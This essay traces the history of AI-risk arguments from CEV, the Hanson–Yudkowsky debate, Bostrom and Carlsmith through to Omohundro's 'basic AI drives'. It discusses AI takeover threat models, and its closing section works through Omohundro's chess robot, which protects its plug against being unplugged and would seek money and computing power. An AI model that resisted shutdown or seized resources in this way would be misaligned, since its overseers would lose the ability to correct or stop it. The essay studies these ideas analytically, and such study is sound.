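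The texts also give little support to the neglectedness explanation. In his 2002 paper, Bostrom left the politics of nuclear war to others, noting that there was already a vast literature on it and that he had nothing to add. He wrote nothing similar about tyranny. He did warn that a small group could rule through a superintelligence, but only if it could choose the machine's goals, which nobody knew how to do in 2002.

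## Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal and the argument that alignment comes first

Two years after Bostrom warned that a superintelligence might serve only its owners or designers, Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way to prevent this. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* suggested that the first superintelligence should work out what humanity would want if people knew more and had thought for longer, and then act on whatever they would agree about. Yudkowsky hoped that a machine with this goal, known as CEV, would give its programmers no special power and leave other people little reason to fight over it. But he thought it was a more urgent problem that nobody yet knew how to give a superintelligence any goal reliably.

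### What humanity would want

In Yudkowsky's simplest example, Fred wants a diamond that is in one of two boxes. He asks for box A, but the diamond is in box B. A friend who knows this and still hands him box A has obeyed Fred without helping him. Yudkowsky uses "volition" for what Fred would choose if he knew better, and "extrapolation" for working that out.

Fred can also be wrong about himself. Suppose he decides to kill Steve and says he is doing it because Steve hurts people. His real motive is hatred, which he believes never justifies killing. If a calmer Fred would be horrified by the murder, his extrapolated volition does not include it.

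The superintelligence would make predictions like these for everyone alive, allowing for how people would influence one another as they learned more. It would act only where the predicted wishes were compatible. A strong, clear preference among 10% of people could outweigh a weak, confused one among 60%, and preventing something would take less agreement than bringing it about. If people's wishes were too scattered to predict, the superintelligence would leave the decision open or shut down. Yudkowsky was already reconsidering some of these rules when he published them. He meant CEV as a starting point that could be replaced by another system, or by no AI at all, if humanity's predicted wishes favored that.

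### Why the programmers would not rule

Two of Yudkowsky's aims were to "avoid hijacking the destiny of humankind" and to avoid giving people alive today a motive to fight over the machine's initial design. He called the programmers "ordinary shmucks" who deserved no larger vote than anyone else.

Yudkowsky wanted a goal that opponents could accept, so he asked what he would advise al-Qaeda programmers to do if they were building a superintelligence and sincerely feared getting it wrong. Neither side would want the other's morality programmed into the machine. Both could accept a machine guided by what everyone would want if they were better informed, since each would expect those wishes to favour its own view.

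The programmers could refuse to go ahead at any point before the final decision to let the machine run. But adjusting it to get a result they preferred would amount to "taking over the world". Yudkowsky wrote, "Steering wheels are forbidden; off switches are not." He also considered appointing a "Last Judge", one person who would look at the predicted outcome and answer only yes or no.

If 80% of people turned out to be selfish at heart, they might vote away the rights of the other 20%. Yudkowsky called this a real possibility, but he kept to his rule and refused to write a bill of rights into the initial design, because that would put the programmers' judgement above everyone else's.

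He applied the rule to his own politics too. He had once been a libertarian who opposed even the smallest contact without consent, but by 2004 he was no longer sure. When a self-described pure libertarian objected that CEV could coerce individuals, Yudkowsky told him to go one step further and not impose libertarianism on humankind. In a 2008 blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*, he repeated that the "good guys" do not build in ideas they happen to like, such as libertarianism or socialism. He could have used these occasions to argue that superintelligence should carry out his politics, but he argued against it.

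### Goals in place of institutions

CEV describes how well-meaning programmers can avoid ruling the world, but it gives nobody else a way to stop them if they change their minds. Its safeguards are the machine's goal, the programmers' consciences and a judge whom the programmers would appoint. When Yudkowsky asked whether rival projects would have anything to fight over, he supposed that someone had already filtered out every project run by people who wanted to take over the world. Filtering them out would take inspectors, laws or force, and he discussed none of these.

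One reason may be that Yudkowsky did not think of a working machine as a ruler. On SL4, he described the existence of a correctly working AI as "transparent", because starting it would simply carry out an approximation of humanity's own collective decision. If that is right, there is no ruler for an institution to restrain. The argument holds only if the machine works and its programmers gave it the goal they promised, and outsiders could not check either.

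Yudkowsky also thought that political argument was a distraction. He told members of SL4 that they could argue about what CEV would decide only if they donated to the Singularity Institute. A donation of $10 covered 48 hours, $200 covered a year, and $1,000 covered the time until the Singularity. Members could still point out problems and discuss the technical side for free. The charge sounds half-humorous, but he was serious in thinking that people preferred arguing about the new world order to doing the work that might prevent extinction. This attitude explains the missing institutions better than libertarianism does, because a libertarian could have written a great deal about restraining whoever controlled the machine.

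Yudkowsky later decided that CEV was too difficult for a first attempt. According to the online encyclopedia entry *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* on Arbital, the first advanced AI should probably carry out limited tasks that people give it, and CEV might be an agreed goal for the second. This change matters a great deal for power, because somebody has to choose the first AI's tasks.

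Arbital's *Moral hazards in AGI development* acknowledges that the people in charge might be tempted to declare themselves "God-Emperors", and warns that overseers could be tempted too. It recommends requiring both programmers and overseers to agree to each task. Neither side should be able to act alone in practice, so the overseers must not be able to rebuild the technology themselves in a month. The 2004 proposal lacked this kind of institutional safeguard, but the entry gives it one sentence and calls the other safety problems "far more difficult".

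Even designing the goal involves choices that look like constitutional politics. Arbital's longer entry describes a way to deal with a selfish majority, which is to hold a yes-or-no vote on humanity's extrapolated wishes, decided by the extrapolated wishes of the project's contributors and weighted by their contribution. Funders and programmers would then have a veto that nobody else had. A commenter raised the opposite problem, that giving everyone equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of almost every researcher, investor and regulator, who would therefore still have a motive to fight.

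In 2023 Yudkowsky added a note acknowledging a flaw Thomas Cederborg had found in one method of combining people's wishes. Under this method, people bargain, and if they cannot agree, a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want everyone else to live in hell, and hell is 100 times as bad as heaven is good. A 1% chance of hell then cancels out a 99% chance of heaven, so everyone else would let that 1% decide almost everything about the future to avoid a random dictator.

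### The severity argument

The case for working on alignment before worrying about who controls the AI has three premises:

- Nobody can rule with an AI that nobody can direct, so a would-be dictator needs alignment as much as a philanthropist does.
- A misaligned superhuman AI may kill everyone.
- Tyranny leaves survivors, and perhaps a way back to freedom.

Yudkowsky stated the first two plainly. Without a technical solution, he wrote, the designer's intentions "will be irrelevant to the outcome". Asked what would happen if al-Qaeda wrote an AI, he answered that it would fill the solar system with tiny copies of the Qur'an. If a well-meaning researcher trained an AI to make people smile, it might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces, and everyone would be just as dead. He put brilliant, well-intentioned researchers with venture capital ahead of terrorists on his list of worries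 because he thought the researchers were far more likely to build an AI first.

He was less consistent about the third premise. He described several outcomes he disliked, including rule by a humane machine god, as better than being dead. But he also wrote that the future of humankind is lost in a case like "With Folded Hands", a story in which robots protect people's lives and take away their liberty.

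This is good evidence for the severity explanation. Yudkowsky considered who would control a superintelligence and gave reasons for putting that question second, at a time when his institute was small and had little to defend. His reasons had nothing to do with how many people were already working to prevent tyranny, so they do not support the neglectedness explanation.

The first premise is most convincing for a superhuman machine with its own goals. A government could use much weaker AI for surveillance, or to replace soldiers who might refuse an order, even if the systems sometimes misbehaved. And if a dictator can't rule without alignment, as the premise implies, then solving alignment removes an obstacle to dictatorship.

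### A worked example

Let p be the probability that the first superhuman AI is misaligned and kills everyone. Let c be the probability that, if it is aligned, somebody uses it to establish a tyranny. The probability of disaster is then p + (1 − p)c.

Suppose that c is 0.2 and that alignment research cuts p from 0.5 to 0.1. The research more than halves the total risk, from 0.6 to 0.28, but it raises the probability of tyranny from 0.1 to 0.18 because the AI is more likely to obey somebody.

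Whether alignment should still come first depends on c and on how bad tyranny is. If extinction counts as a loss of 1 and tyranny as a loss of t, the expected loss is p + (1 − p)ct. The last column of the table shows whether lowering p or c by one percentage point would reduce that loss more, starting from a p of 0.5.

| c | t | Expected loss if p = 0.5 | Expected loss if p = 0.1 | Better target at p = 0.5 |
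|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.19 | Misalignment |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.60 | 0.28 | Misalignment |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.70 | 0.46 | Tyranny |
| 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.46 | Misalignment |
| 0.8 | 1 | 0.90 | 0.82 | Tyranny |
| 0.8 | 2 | 1.30 | 1.54 | Tyranny |

Alignment research can be worth doing without being the best thing to do. If c is 0.2, alignment research reduces the expected loss unless tyranny is more than five times as bad as extinction, but preventing tyranny becomes the better target once tyranny is about 1.4 times as bad as extinction. If c is 0.8, alignment research does harm once tyranny is more than 1.25 times as bad.

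The ranking also changes as the research succeeds. If both outcomes are equally bad, it is better to work on reducing whichever of p and c is larger. Someone who accepts the original numbers should therefore start by working on misalignment and switch to preventing tyranny once p falls below 0.2.

The comparison assumes that lowering either probability by a percentage point takes the same effort. Lowering c might be much easier because far fewer people work on tyranny, or much harder because powerful people would resist. The example also treats p and c as independent. In the racing model by Armstrong and colleagues, teams take fewer precautions when they dread a rival's victory, so making it harder for the winner to dominate everyone could lower p as well.

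### How likely is tyranny if the AI is aligned?

Nate Soares (2022), in *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future*, gives an argument for a low c. Soares, who then ran MIRI, often heard the objection that a small group should not have so much control over the future. He agreed that such a group should not decide how the future goes. But he argued that no competent worldwide collaboration existed, so whoever happened to be in a position to prevent a catastrophe would have to act. He thought that group should first end the immediate danger, then hand the larger decisions to a process that left room for moral progress.

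Soares thought that failing at alignment and dying was "by far the most likely outcome". He was much more optimistic about what would happen if alignment succeeded, partly because he expected that people able to save the world would also tend to be willing to give up power afterwards. The serious alignment researchers he knew all wanted to avoid imposing their own values.

That may be a fair description of the researchers, but they may not make the decisions. A company's owners or a government could take over a working system, and people Soares had never met could use a published method. His argument best fits a small, secretive project whose members both built and controlled the AI. Even for such a project, one commenter objected that no neutral process exists, because choosing how people's values should develop already favours some values over others.

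### Could tyranny be worse than extinction?

If life under a tyranny is bearable, or if people might eventually escape it, t is below 1. If life is worse than not existing and the regime never ends, t could be far above 1. The severity argument therefore depends on there being a "way back", which some of the early writers had already given reasons to doubt. Caplan's reasons for expecting a totalitarian world government to last did not depend on AI. Obedient AI would add another, because it could keep enforcing the founder's wishes after his death.

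In a rough research note, *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover*, Davidson (2025) goes further and leans towards thinking that a human takeover would be worse. He found the AI systems of the time more patient, honest and selfless than people, because their developers rewarded those traits, while evolution had often rewarded selfishness. If an AI seized power, its training would have failed, but perhaps only in part. It might have kept decent values and lost only its reluctance to take control. A person who seized power would probably be unusually ruthless, and might be vengeful or sadistic.

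Davidson also gives reasons on the other side. Developers may train future systems mostly on automated tasks that reward productivity, so a system that took over might use the future for something people would find almost worthless. A dictator with no rivals and enormous wealth would also have less to gain by mistreating anyone. Davidson is comparing rule by an AI with rule by a human dictator, and some of the AI takeovers he considers would leave a good deal of value in the world. His comparison therefore shows that "AI takeover" covers much more than extinction, but not that tyranny is worse than extinction.

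In the LessWrong discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one commenter said that people in the field had not overlooked the question. He recalled that it was a common topic at the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group, and that he and others had concluded that a human takeover would probably be better on average. His account supports the severity explanation, but a recollection of private conversations is hard to check, and people outside these groups may not share the conclusion.

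### Nielsen's objection

In *ASI existential risk*, the physicist Michael Nielsen (2025) argues that the basic danger of artificial superintelligence (ASI) is the power it would confer, whether people or out-of-control machines used it. He doesn't deny that an AI could escape control, but he thinks focusing on this has led people to neglect the broader danger.

Nielsen's main example is a member of a doomsday cult who asks a superintelligence to design a virus as contagious as measles and as lethal as Ebola. An aligned system might refuse, but many people want systems without such limits, and removing them can be cheap. He cites work by the biologist Kevin Esvelt and colleagues, who spent a few hundred dollars retraining an openly available model to be much more helpful to someone seeking a pandemic virus. If science contains some cheap way to kill most of humanity, a machine that greatly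 speeds up science may find it. Aligning one system does little to prevent this if other people can build or alter their own.

Alignment research could even make matters worse, because it makes AI systems more reliable and easier to sell, which speeds up the development of superintelligence and leaves governments less time to prepare. Nielsen says companies will supply this kind of safety because it is profitable, while there is still far too little work on preventing dangerous technologies from spreading.

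To add this to the example, let b be the probability that anyone builds superhuman AI within 20 years, and let c cover every disaster that people might cause with an aligned system. The total risk is then b × [p + (1 − p)c]. If c is 0.2, alignment research cuts the bracketed term from 0.6 to 0.28, so b would have to more than double to cancel the benefit. If c is 0.8, the term falls only from 0.9 to 0.82, and a 10% increase in b would cancel the benefit. Nielsen doesn't give these probabilities, but his argument is strong only if c is high.

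It also applies more to commercially useful techniques, such as training on human feedback, than to the rest of alignment research. A method for detecting a deceptive model probably does less to hasten superintelligence, although it could give a company the confidence to go ahead.

Nielsen's objection does not clearly favour more work on power concentration. A cultist with a virus is dangerous because power has spread too widely, and the obvious remedy, restricting access to the most capable systems, would concentrate it. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid choosing between spreading power and concentrating it by giving it to no one in particular, whereas OpenAI's founders later hoped to share it widely.

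Others have proposed changing the goal of the research. *Symbiosis, not alignment, as the goal for liberal democracies*, an article in the journal AI and Ethics, argues against making AI that always tries to do what its operators want. *De-emphasise alignment, emphasise restraint*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that having no AI systems whose goals always call for more resources, even if alignment remained unsolved, would be better than having aligned systems with such goals. Limiting AI systems' goals in this way could reduce both p and c, but it would require an authority strong enough to enforce the limit on every company and government.

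## The Hanson–Yudkowsky debate, Superintelligence and the assumption of a sudden lead

To dominate the world with AI, a human or a machine first has to get far ahead of everyone else. In late 2008, Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson used their shared blog, Overcoming Bias, to debate how likely such a lead was. Yudkowsky expected one AI system to improve itself until nothing else could compete with it. Hanson expected many companies and systems to improve together, because they would trade with and copy one another. MIRI later collected the posts in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). "Foom" is their word for very rapid self-improvement.

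Hanson and Yudkowsky had a lot in common. In *Two draft papers* (Hanson, 2006), a message to the Extropians' mailing list, Hanson comments on drafts of Yudkowsky's chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*. Both men recommended freezing the dead for possible revival. Hanson leaned towards free markets, and Yudkowsky, though no longer a firm libertarian, still called himself strongly individualistic. If politics determined which danger people saw, the two should have seen much the same one.

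### One system or a whole economy

Hanson began with an imaginary company, UberTool, which makes tools that help it make better tools. It sells almost nothing and keeps improving in private until its costs are low enough to take over most industries. He asked what would convince an investor that this could work. The nearest real case he knew was Douglas Engelbart, whose team demonstrated the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968. Engelbart had understood early that computers could help people build better computers, yet he lost most of his funding within a few years and his team broke up. Hanson thought this happened because useful tools need thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of makers and users.

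Yudkowsky thought that AI would differ from every earlier tool. The human brain did not redesign the natural selection that produced it, and people invented science without redesigning the brain. An AI that could rewrite its own code would be improving its own ability to make improvements, so its progress would speed up as it improved. He expected little to happen below some threshold of ability and a great deal above it, because a weak AI would get nowhere, much as a chimpanzee would if told to rewrite its own brain.

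Hanson accepted that such loops exist, but he argued that dozens of them run at once in a real economy, along with diminishing returns, and that the result is usually ordinary exponential growth. He argued that one project would need a long series of deep insights that nobody else had to get far ahead. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would make it about a million times more effective, which he thought was still nowhere near enough to overtake the world.

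They also disagreed about what an AI system mostly consists of. Hanson thought it was content, meaning a huge stock of knowledge that developers could share if they adopted common standards. Yudkowsky thought it was architecture, meaning the system's basic design. He thought systems with different designs couldn't use each other's knowledge, because even if two of them had learned what an apple is, they would store that knowledge in incompatible forms.

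Yudkowsky's best example of a sudden lead involves uploaded human minds. In it, uploads already think 10,000 times as fast as people, and one state finds a way to make them 50% faster. If the state keeps the method to itself for 50 minutes, its uploads gain about half a year of extra thinking time, in which they may find the next improvement. Yudkowsky did not insist on such speeds, and said that even a two-year takeoff would support his main argument. Hanson replied that if the rest of the world noticed after one year, it would have another year to destroy the AI.

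Hanson thought AI was important, and in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* he predicted a change more dramatic than the agricultural and industrial revolutions. He doubted only that a single project would keep most of the gains.

### Similar politics, different dangers

In December 2008 Hanson asked Yudkowsky which of two problems he meant by "friendly AI". The first, which Hanson called project friendliness, is how the winners of a race to build AI treat the losers, and is close to power concentration. The second, product friendliness, is whether the AI cooperates with its makers or rebels, and is close to misalignment. Yudkowsky chose product friendliness "without the tiniest trace of hesitation".

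He did not claim that politics was irrelevant. He wrote that the mathematical problem humanity faced was not the only part of the problem, "just the only impossible part". He also thought that testing an AI while it was weak would not reveal what it would value once it was strong. He had made the same severity argument in his 2004 proposal, but here he was directly answering someone who had offered power concentration as the alternative.

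Hanson thought that people could manage both problems with familiar institutions. Competing projects could buy shares in each other, much as players in the board game Imperial may find it cheaper to buy an enemy country than to fight it. Leaks and common standards would also narrow the gaps between projects. Like pit bull owners, developers would need to show that they could pay for any harm their creations did, perhaps through insurance. He expected the inequality from most races to be "moderate and tolerable".

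He did allow for exceptions. If one group made the last breakthrough in copying human brains when computers were already cheap, it could gain enormous wealth and spend it as it liked. But he worried more about what people would do if they expected this. A government that believes its rival is about to win everything has a reason to share nothing, suppress dissent at home and race as fast as it can, so enough talk of a decisive race could start one.

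Yudkowsky answered that a winner-take-all race is a fact about the technology, not an attitude. He distinguished three possibilities. Progress might be so smooth that nobody could pull ahead, even by working in secret. It might be uneven enough for one project to dominate if everyone kept their discoveries private, but not if they shared them. Or it might come in jumps so large that whoever made the next discovery could take over the world, even if everyone had shared everything up to then. He thought nanotechnology probably belonged in the second case and AI in the third. Hanson's warning about self-fulfilling prophecies applies only to the second.

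This is fairly good evidence for the inherited-theory explanation. Hanson and Yudkowsky moved in the same circle and both valued individual freedom, but they disagreed about takeoff and emphasised different dangers accordingly.

However, Hanson did not put power concentration first either. Because he did not expect a sudden lead, he worried less about AI in general. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019), he said it was still too early to put much effort into AI risk, since people would understand the problem better later. His politics may also have made him less worried. Property rights and insurance protect people who own something or can sue, and someone on the left with the same forecast might have asked what would happen to everyone else. So each man's assumption about takeoff seems to have determined whether he pictured one winner or many, while his politics may have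 affected how much he worried about a world with many winners.

Two people are a small sample, and they differed in other ways. Hanson relied on the literature on economic growth, which Yudkowsky thought was the wrong place to look. Yudkowsky himself listed professional outlook among the hidden sources of persistent disagreement.

They also had different hopes. To Yudkowsky, a future without a singleton was "obviously abhorrent". He thought rival powers would waste most of the universe's resources on defence and conquest, and nobody could rescue the captives of a sadist who owned a well-defended star. He suspected that Hanson felt nearly the opposite about singletons. Each may therefore have found the forecast that suited his hopes more believable, so that his politics shaped his theory. But Yudkowsky wanted a singleton with or without a fast takeoff. He said that if AI could not improve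 itself quickly, he would try to create one some other way, perhaps as a system under majority control.

### From a fast takeoff to a decisive lead

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) turned Yudkowsky's side of the debate into a longer and more careful argument. Bostrom expressed the speed of improvement as the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, divided by how hard it is to improve further. Once the system does most of the work on itself, the effort grows with its ability, and progress accelerates unless the work becomes harder at least as fast.

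The next step is the decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one project or one AI system to dominate the world. In past races for technologies such as nuclear weapons, the runner-up was often months or years behind. How much such a gap matters depends on how fast everyone is moving. If the leader is a time L ahead of a follower on the same path, and capability doubles every D, the leader is 2^(L/D) times as capable. For a lead of three months:

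| Capability doubles every | Leader's capability relative to the follower's |
|---|---|
| Year | 1.2 times |
| Four months | 1.7 times |
| Month | 8 times |
| Week | About 8,000 times |

With the same time lag, a follower has a slightly worse product when progress is slow but can hardly compete when it is fast.

The formula assumes that the follower learns nothing from the leader, so the leaks Hanson described would shrink the gap. If rivals can copy everything the leader did more than two weeks ago, the effective lead is two weeks. With capability doubling weekly, the leader's advantage then falls from a factor of 8,000 to a factor of four. The formula also treats capability as a single quantity. Nobody knows how many times more capable a system would have to be to defeat an army, or whether a large enough advantage in research could make up for having no factories.

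From there Bostrom argued that the world's future would depend on the leading system's goals, which would probably not be the ones its makers intended. A sudden takeoff would also make this problem harder to fix. If progress is gradual, people can expect to see weaker systems misbehave and correct them, but in a sudden jump the first serious failure may involve a system that nobody can stop.

### The people who hold the lead

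The arithmetic is the same for an AI that has escaped control and for a company whose AI obeys it. An advantage of 8,000 to one would make the company's executives the most powerful people in history. The prospect of a sudden lead should therefore have drawn attention to them as well.

The 2008 debate addressed the concentration of power to some extent. Carl Shulman, who contributed guest posts, very much doubted that any American or Chinese president who understood the situation would leave a project with a sudden lead in private hands. He also pointed out that people could live on their investments while uploads did the work only if the uploads were obedient, and that a government could use a population of equally obedient uploads to take over the world. This is close to Dubarle's question about a machine that outplays everyone on its owner's behalf. But Shulman also saw benefits, since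 a state with such a lead could disarm the world's dictatorships and solve problems that countries fail to solve together.

Yudkowsky treated the subject as an ethical question. In "Not Taking Over the World", he asked Hanson what he would do with unlimited power. He argued that a person with such power would have no need to crush enemies or watch for rebels, so anyone who still did these things would be a tyrant who enjoyed power. This is a reasonable account of how such a person ought to behave, but it gives little reason to expect that they would behave that way.

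Hanson paid more attention to how such a project would look to outsiders. He admitted that he would seize a ring of power if he thought someone worse was about to take it, and that the others in the room might kill him first. He told Yudkowsky several times that most people would see a plan to build an AI that takes over the world as an act of war, even if the AI's values were kind. Yudkowsky thought this was unfair to a project designed to give its programmers no special say.

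Bostrom gave a more practical reason to worry less about people. The United States alone had nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to impose a world government. Human organisations may hold back because they dislike risk, are unsure what they want, or can't trust their own members to go along. Bostrom thought a superintelligent agent would have fewer of these inhibitions. His argument is fair for the 1940s but much weaker for a group with an obedient superintelligence, because the machine could plan the takeover, estimate its risks and replace the officials who might have refused to take part.

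A fast takeoff therefore explains why the early writers expected a single winner, but not why they expected the winner to be a machine. To expect that, they also had to believe that the machine would be extremely difficult to control, and most of them did. A sudden lead makes both misalignment and power concentration more dangerous, because there is less time to find out that an AI is misaligned and nobody can resist whoever commands an aligned one.

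### Dropping the jump

Some of the most careful criticism of the argument came from Bostrom's own institute, where Tom Adamczewski worked on *A shift in arguments for AI risk* (Adamczewski, 2019), published in May 2019. He identified three features of the case in *Superintelligence*: misalignment as the source of danger, a sharp jump in capabilities, and a likely existential catastrophe as the result. He found that newer arguments had abandoned some of these. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace dropped the jump but kept misalignment, arguing that human values could gradually stop determining the future. Others had moved on to misuse of AI and war between great powers, neither of which depends on misalignment.

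Adamczewski did not think the newer arguments were better. They were much less detailed, and many of the harms they described fell short of an existential catastrophe. It was also often unclear why AI would cause these harms more than any other important technology would. He mainly asked people to say which argument actually motivated them, since someone who fears a sudden jump and someone who fears a war should probably fund different research.

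Christiano had argued against a sudden jump in a 2018 post, "Takeoff Speeds". He defined a slow takeoff as one in which the world economy doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even that would be far faster growth than any in history. He expected a slow takeoff mainly because someone would probably build a slightly worse AI before anyone built an extremely capable one. The slightly worse AI would already be very valuable, so companies would have put it to work, and the next system would arrive in a world that AI had changed. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, the post revisited some of Hanson's arguments and added new ones, though Christiano still gave a fast takeoff about a one-in-three chance.

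Unlike Hanson, Christiano did not conclude that the danger was remote. He kept working on alignment, and in 2019 he described how misaligned systems could take over without a sudden leap.

Ben Garfinkel, another researcher at the Future of Humanity Institute, examined the older arguments in the podcast interview *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). *Superintelligence* had brought him into the field, and he had once found it quite convincing, but he came to doubt what he called the "brain in a box" scenario, in which a system with roughly human abilities appears in a world otherwise much like today's and soon far surpasses people. He thought it more likely that AI would overtake people at one task after another. By the time one system could do everything a person can, it might already be much better than people at most things, and it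 would share the world with many other powerful systems.

Under those conditions, people would probably see smaller failures first. Garfinkel compared this to climate change, which governments have handled badly, but much better than they would have if it had happened overnight.

He had other objections:

- Bostrom and Yudkowsky argued that most possible goals for an AI would be harmful. But most possible aeroplanes have at least one window open, and nobody concludes that airlines will fly them that way. What matters is how engineers choose among the possibilities.
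- Thought experiments such as the paperclip factory assume that people must state what they want exactly. Machine learning already produces systems that recognise faces, which nobody can define exactly either.
- Apart from one book and a collection of essays, there was very little detailed writing on the subject, and hardly any sceptical experts had examined it point by point.

Garfinkel still thought AI was among the best things to work on, but he was uncomfortable that so much money and so many careers depended on arguments in this condition. His general case for working on AI included political dangers that don't require a jump. If machines eventually do almost all work, most people will have little economic value to offer, and he thought this could be bad for their political representation. He pointed out that the move to farming seems to have brought more hierarchy and autocracy, though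 the people living through it probably never noticed. This is an early form of the argument about gradual disempowerment. Garfinkel's example gives the inherited-theory explanation some support, because he doubted the jump and also took a wider range of dangers seriously, although his interest in politics may not have come from those doubts.

Joseph Carlsmith's work points the other way. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021), written at Open Philanthropy, he replied that a sudden or concentrated takeoff had never been essential to the basic argument as he understood it. Very capable artificial agents would be powerful, and if their objectives were faulty, they could have reasons to take power from people. He divided this into six claims about the period up to 2070:

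- Developers will be able to build AI systems that are highly capable, make plans and understand how power works.
- They will have strong incentives to do so.
- It will be much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that merely look good enough to use.
- Some of the systems that people put to use will seek power in harmful ways.
- Together, these systems will permanently disempower almost everyone.
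- This will be an existential catastrophe.

Carlsmith put the chance that all six claims are true at about 5%, and raised this to more than 10% in May 2022. None of the claims requires one system to get ahead of the rest. The fifth is about the combined effect of all the power-seeking, which could come from thousands of systems in different companies.

He is right that an argument of this kind doesn't need the jump. His claim is less convincing as history, and he made it only about himself and various others he knew. In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky spent weeks arguing about whether one system could outgrow the world, and Hanson said the speed of that growth was the hardest thing to believe. The basic worry may have stayed the same, but *Superintelligence*, the best-known written case for it, depended on a sudden lead to get from a misaligned system to a single unstoppable one.

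If Carlsmith is right, though, the takeoff assumption can't be the reason misalignment stayed the top priority. He and Christiano both gave it less weight than Yudkowsky had, and both kept working on misalignment. By the test set out at the start, that counts against the part of the inherited-theory explanation that relies on takeoff. It doesn't count against the other part, because Carlsmith's systems still make plans in pursuit of objectives. He also restricted his subject to systems that seek power in ways nobody intended, so his six claims don't cover a dictator with obedient AI. He acknowledged that there were many other ways to worry about AI.

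### The assumption in 2026

Neither side of the 2008 debate predicted how AI would develop. Yudkowsky rejected neural networks and expected progress to come from deep theoretical insight. Hanson called it "pure fantasy" to expect human-level intelligence from raw data and the right architecture. Today's leading systems are neural networks that learn from vast amounts of text and other data. Yudkowsky has since acknowledged that this approach became powerful and general much sooner than he had argued it would.

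Hanson has so far been more accurate than Yudkowsky about whether there would be a single winner. Several companies compete at the frontier with broadly similar methods, they learn quickly from each other, and none can dominate the world. But the loop Yudkowsky described has also begun. AI companies now use their own systems to write software and help with research on the next ones, although people still set the direction.

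Frequent changes of leader are evidence that leads are short, but short leads are reassuring only while progress is slow enough to keep the leader's advantage small. Suppose that capability doubles every year and AI then makes research ten times as fast. The doubling time falls to about five weeks. A developer with a three-month lead, who used to be about 1.2 times as capable as the follower, is now nearly six times as capable, even if the follower is still only three months behind.

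Published comparisons could also miss the lead that matters most. Hanson's UberTool sold a few minor patents and kept its best tools for its own use. An AI company that did the same would look level with its rivals in every ranking of released models, and at first only its own staff would know it was ahead.

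## Rational-agent theory and the picture of a single dangerous AI

Carlsmith stopped relying on a sudden takeoff, but he kept the other half of the founders' theory, the rational agent. The idea of a rational agent came from economics and mathematics, and AI researchers had adopted it before the Singularity Institute existed. It explains fairly well why people worried about what a machine would want, but not why they so often pictured only one machine.

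### Expected utility

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved a theorem about how a sensible person chooses when the results are uncertain. If the person's preferences meet a few conditions, each outcome can be assigned a number, called its utility, so that the person always prefers the option with the highest expected utility. An option's expected utility is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. For example, an even chance of a utility of 100 or 0 has an expected utility of 50, so the person would choose it over a certain utility of 40.

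The conditions sound mild. The person can compare any two options, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they also prefer A to C. If they prefer A to B, they also prefer a 30% chance of A to a 30% chance of B, as long as the other 70% is the same in both cases. No outcome is so good or bad that even the tiniest chance of it determines their choice.

The usual defence of these conditions is that breaking them is expensive. In *AGI-08 Talk*, the computer scientist Steve Omohundro (2009) gives the example of someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis. If this person pays $10 for each move, they spend $30 to end up back where they started.

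AI researchers adopted the same ideal. Russell and Subramanian wrote in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995) that AI had relied on a theory of perfect rationality "since its inception". Russell and Norvig's *Artificial Intelligence* (1995), which became the standard textbook, organised the whole subject around agents that receive information from an environment and act on it as successfully as possible, by a measure of success that somebody has to choose.

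### The chess robot and its plug

The best-known use of this theory in AI safety is "The Basic AI Drives" (Omohundro, 2008). Omohundro argued that even a chess-playing robot would be dangerous unless its designers took great care. By "drives" he meant tendencies that any sufficiently advanced AI system would have unless something explicitly counteracted them.

Suppose a robot's utility is the number of chess games it wins this year. If it keeps running, it will win 1,000, but there is a 10% chance that its owner will unplug it on 1 January.

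- If the robot does nothing, it expects 0.9 × 1,000 + 0.1 × 0 = 900 wins.
- If it spends the time of 20 games on making sure nobody can unplug it, it expects 980.

The robot therefore protects its plug, although it has no fear of death and nobody told it to survive. More generally, let V be how well the agent expects its goal to turn out if it keeps running, and W how well if someone switches it off. Let q be the probability that someone will switch it off, and c what the agent loses by preventing this. The agent gains by resisting whenever q(V − W) is greater than c. The goal affects this only through V − W, so the same condition applies to a robot that makes paperclips and one that looks for a cure for cancer.

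"Almost any goal" has exceptions, though. W is close to V if the job is nearly finished or an equally good machine would take over, and c is high if a failed attempt would lead the owner to scrap the robot.

By the same reasoning, the robot would have other drives. Omohundro (2013), in *Rational agents have universal drives*, expects it to break into computers and rob banks, since computing power and money would help it play better chess. It would also resist an owner who wanted it to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. Omohundro recommended both giving such machines cooperative goals, which MIRI worked on almost exclusively, and creating laws and ways to enforce them, like those that usually keep human sociopaths from doing harm.

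Some people found the argument absurd. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, recalled red-faced audience members standing up to shout at him. *The fantasies around basic AI drives* (Responsible Intelligent Systems, 2018), on a Utrecht University website, objects that a chess program searches only among chess moves, which don't include guarding its plug, so its goal has no meaning outside the game. This is true of ordinary chess programs, however fast they run. But Omohundro's robot has a model of the world that includes its owner and its plug. His argument therefore applies only if companies build systems that plan in the real world, which they have good commercial reasons to do.

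### MIRI's agenda

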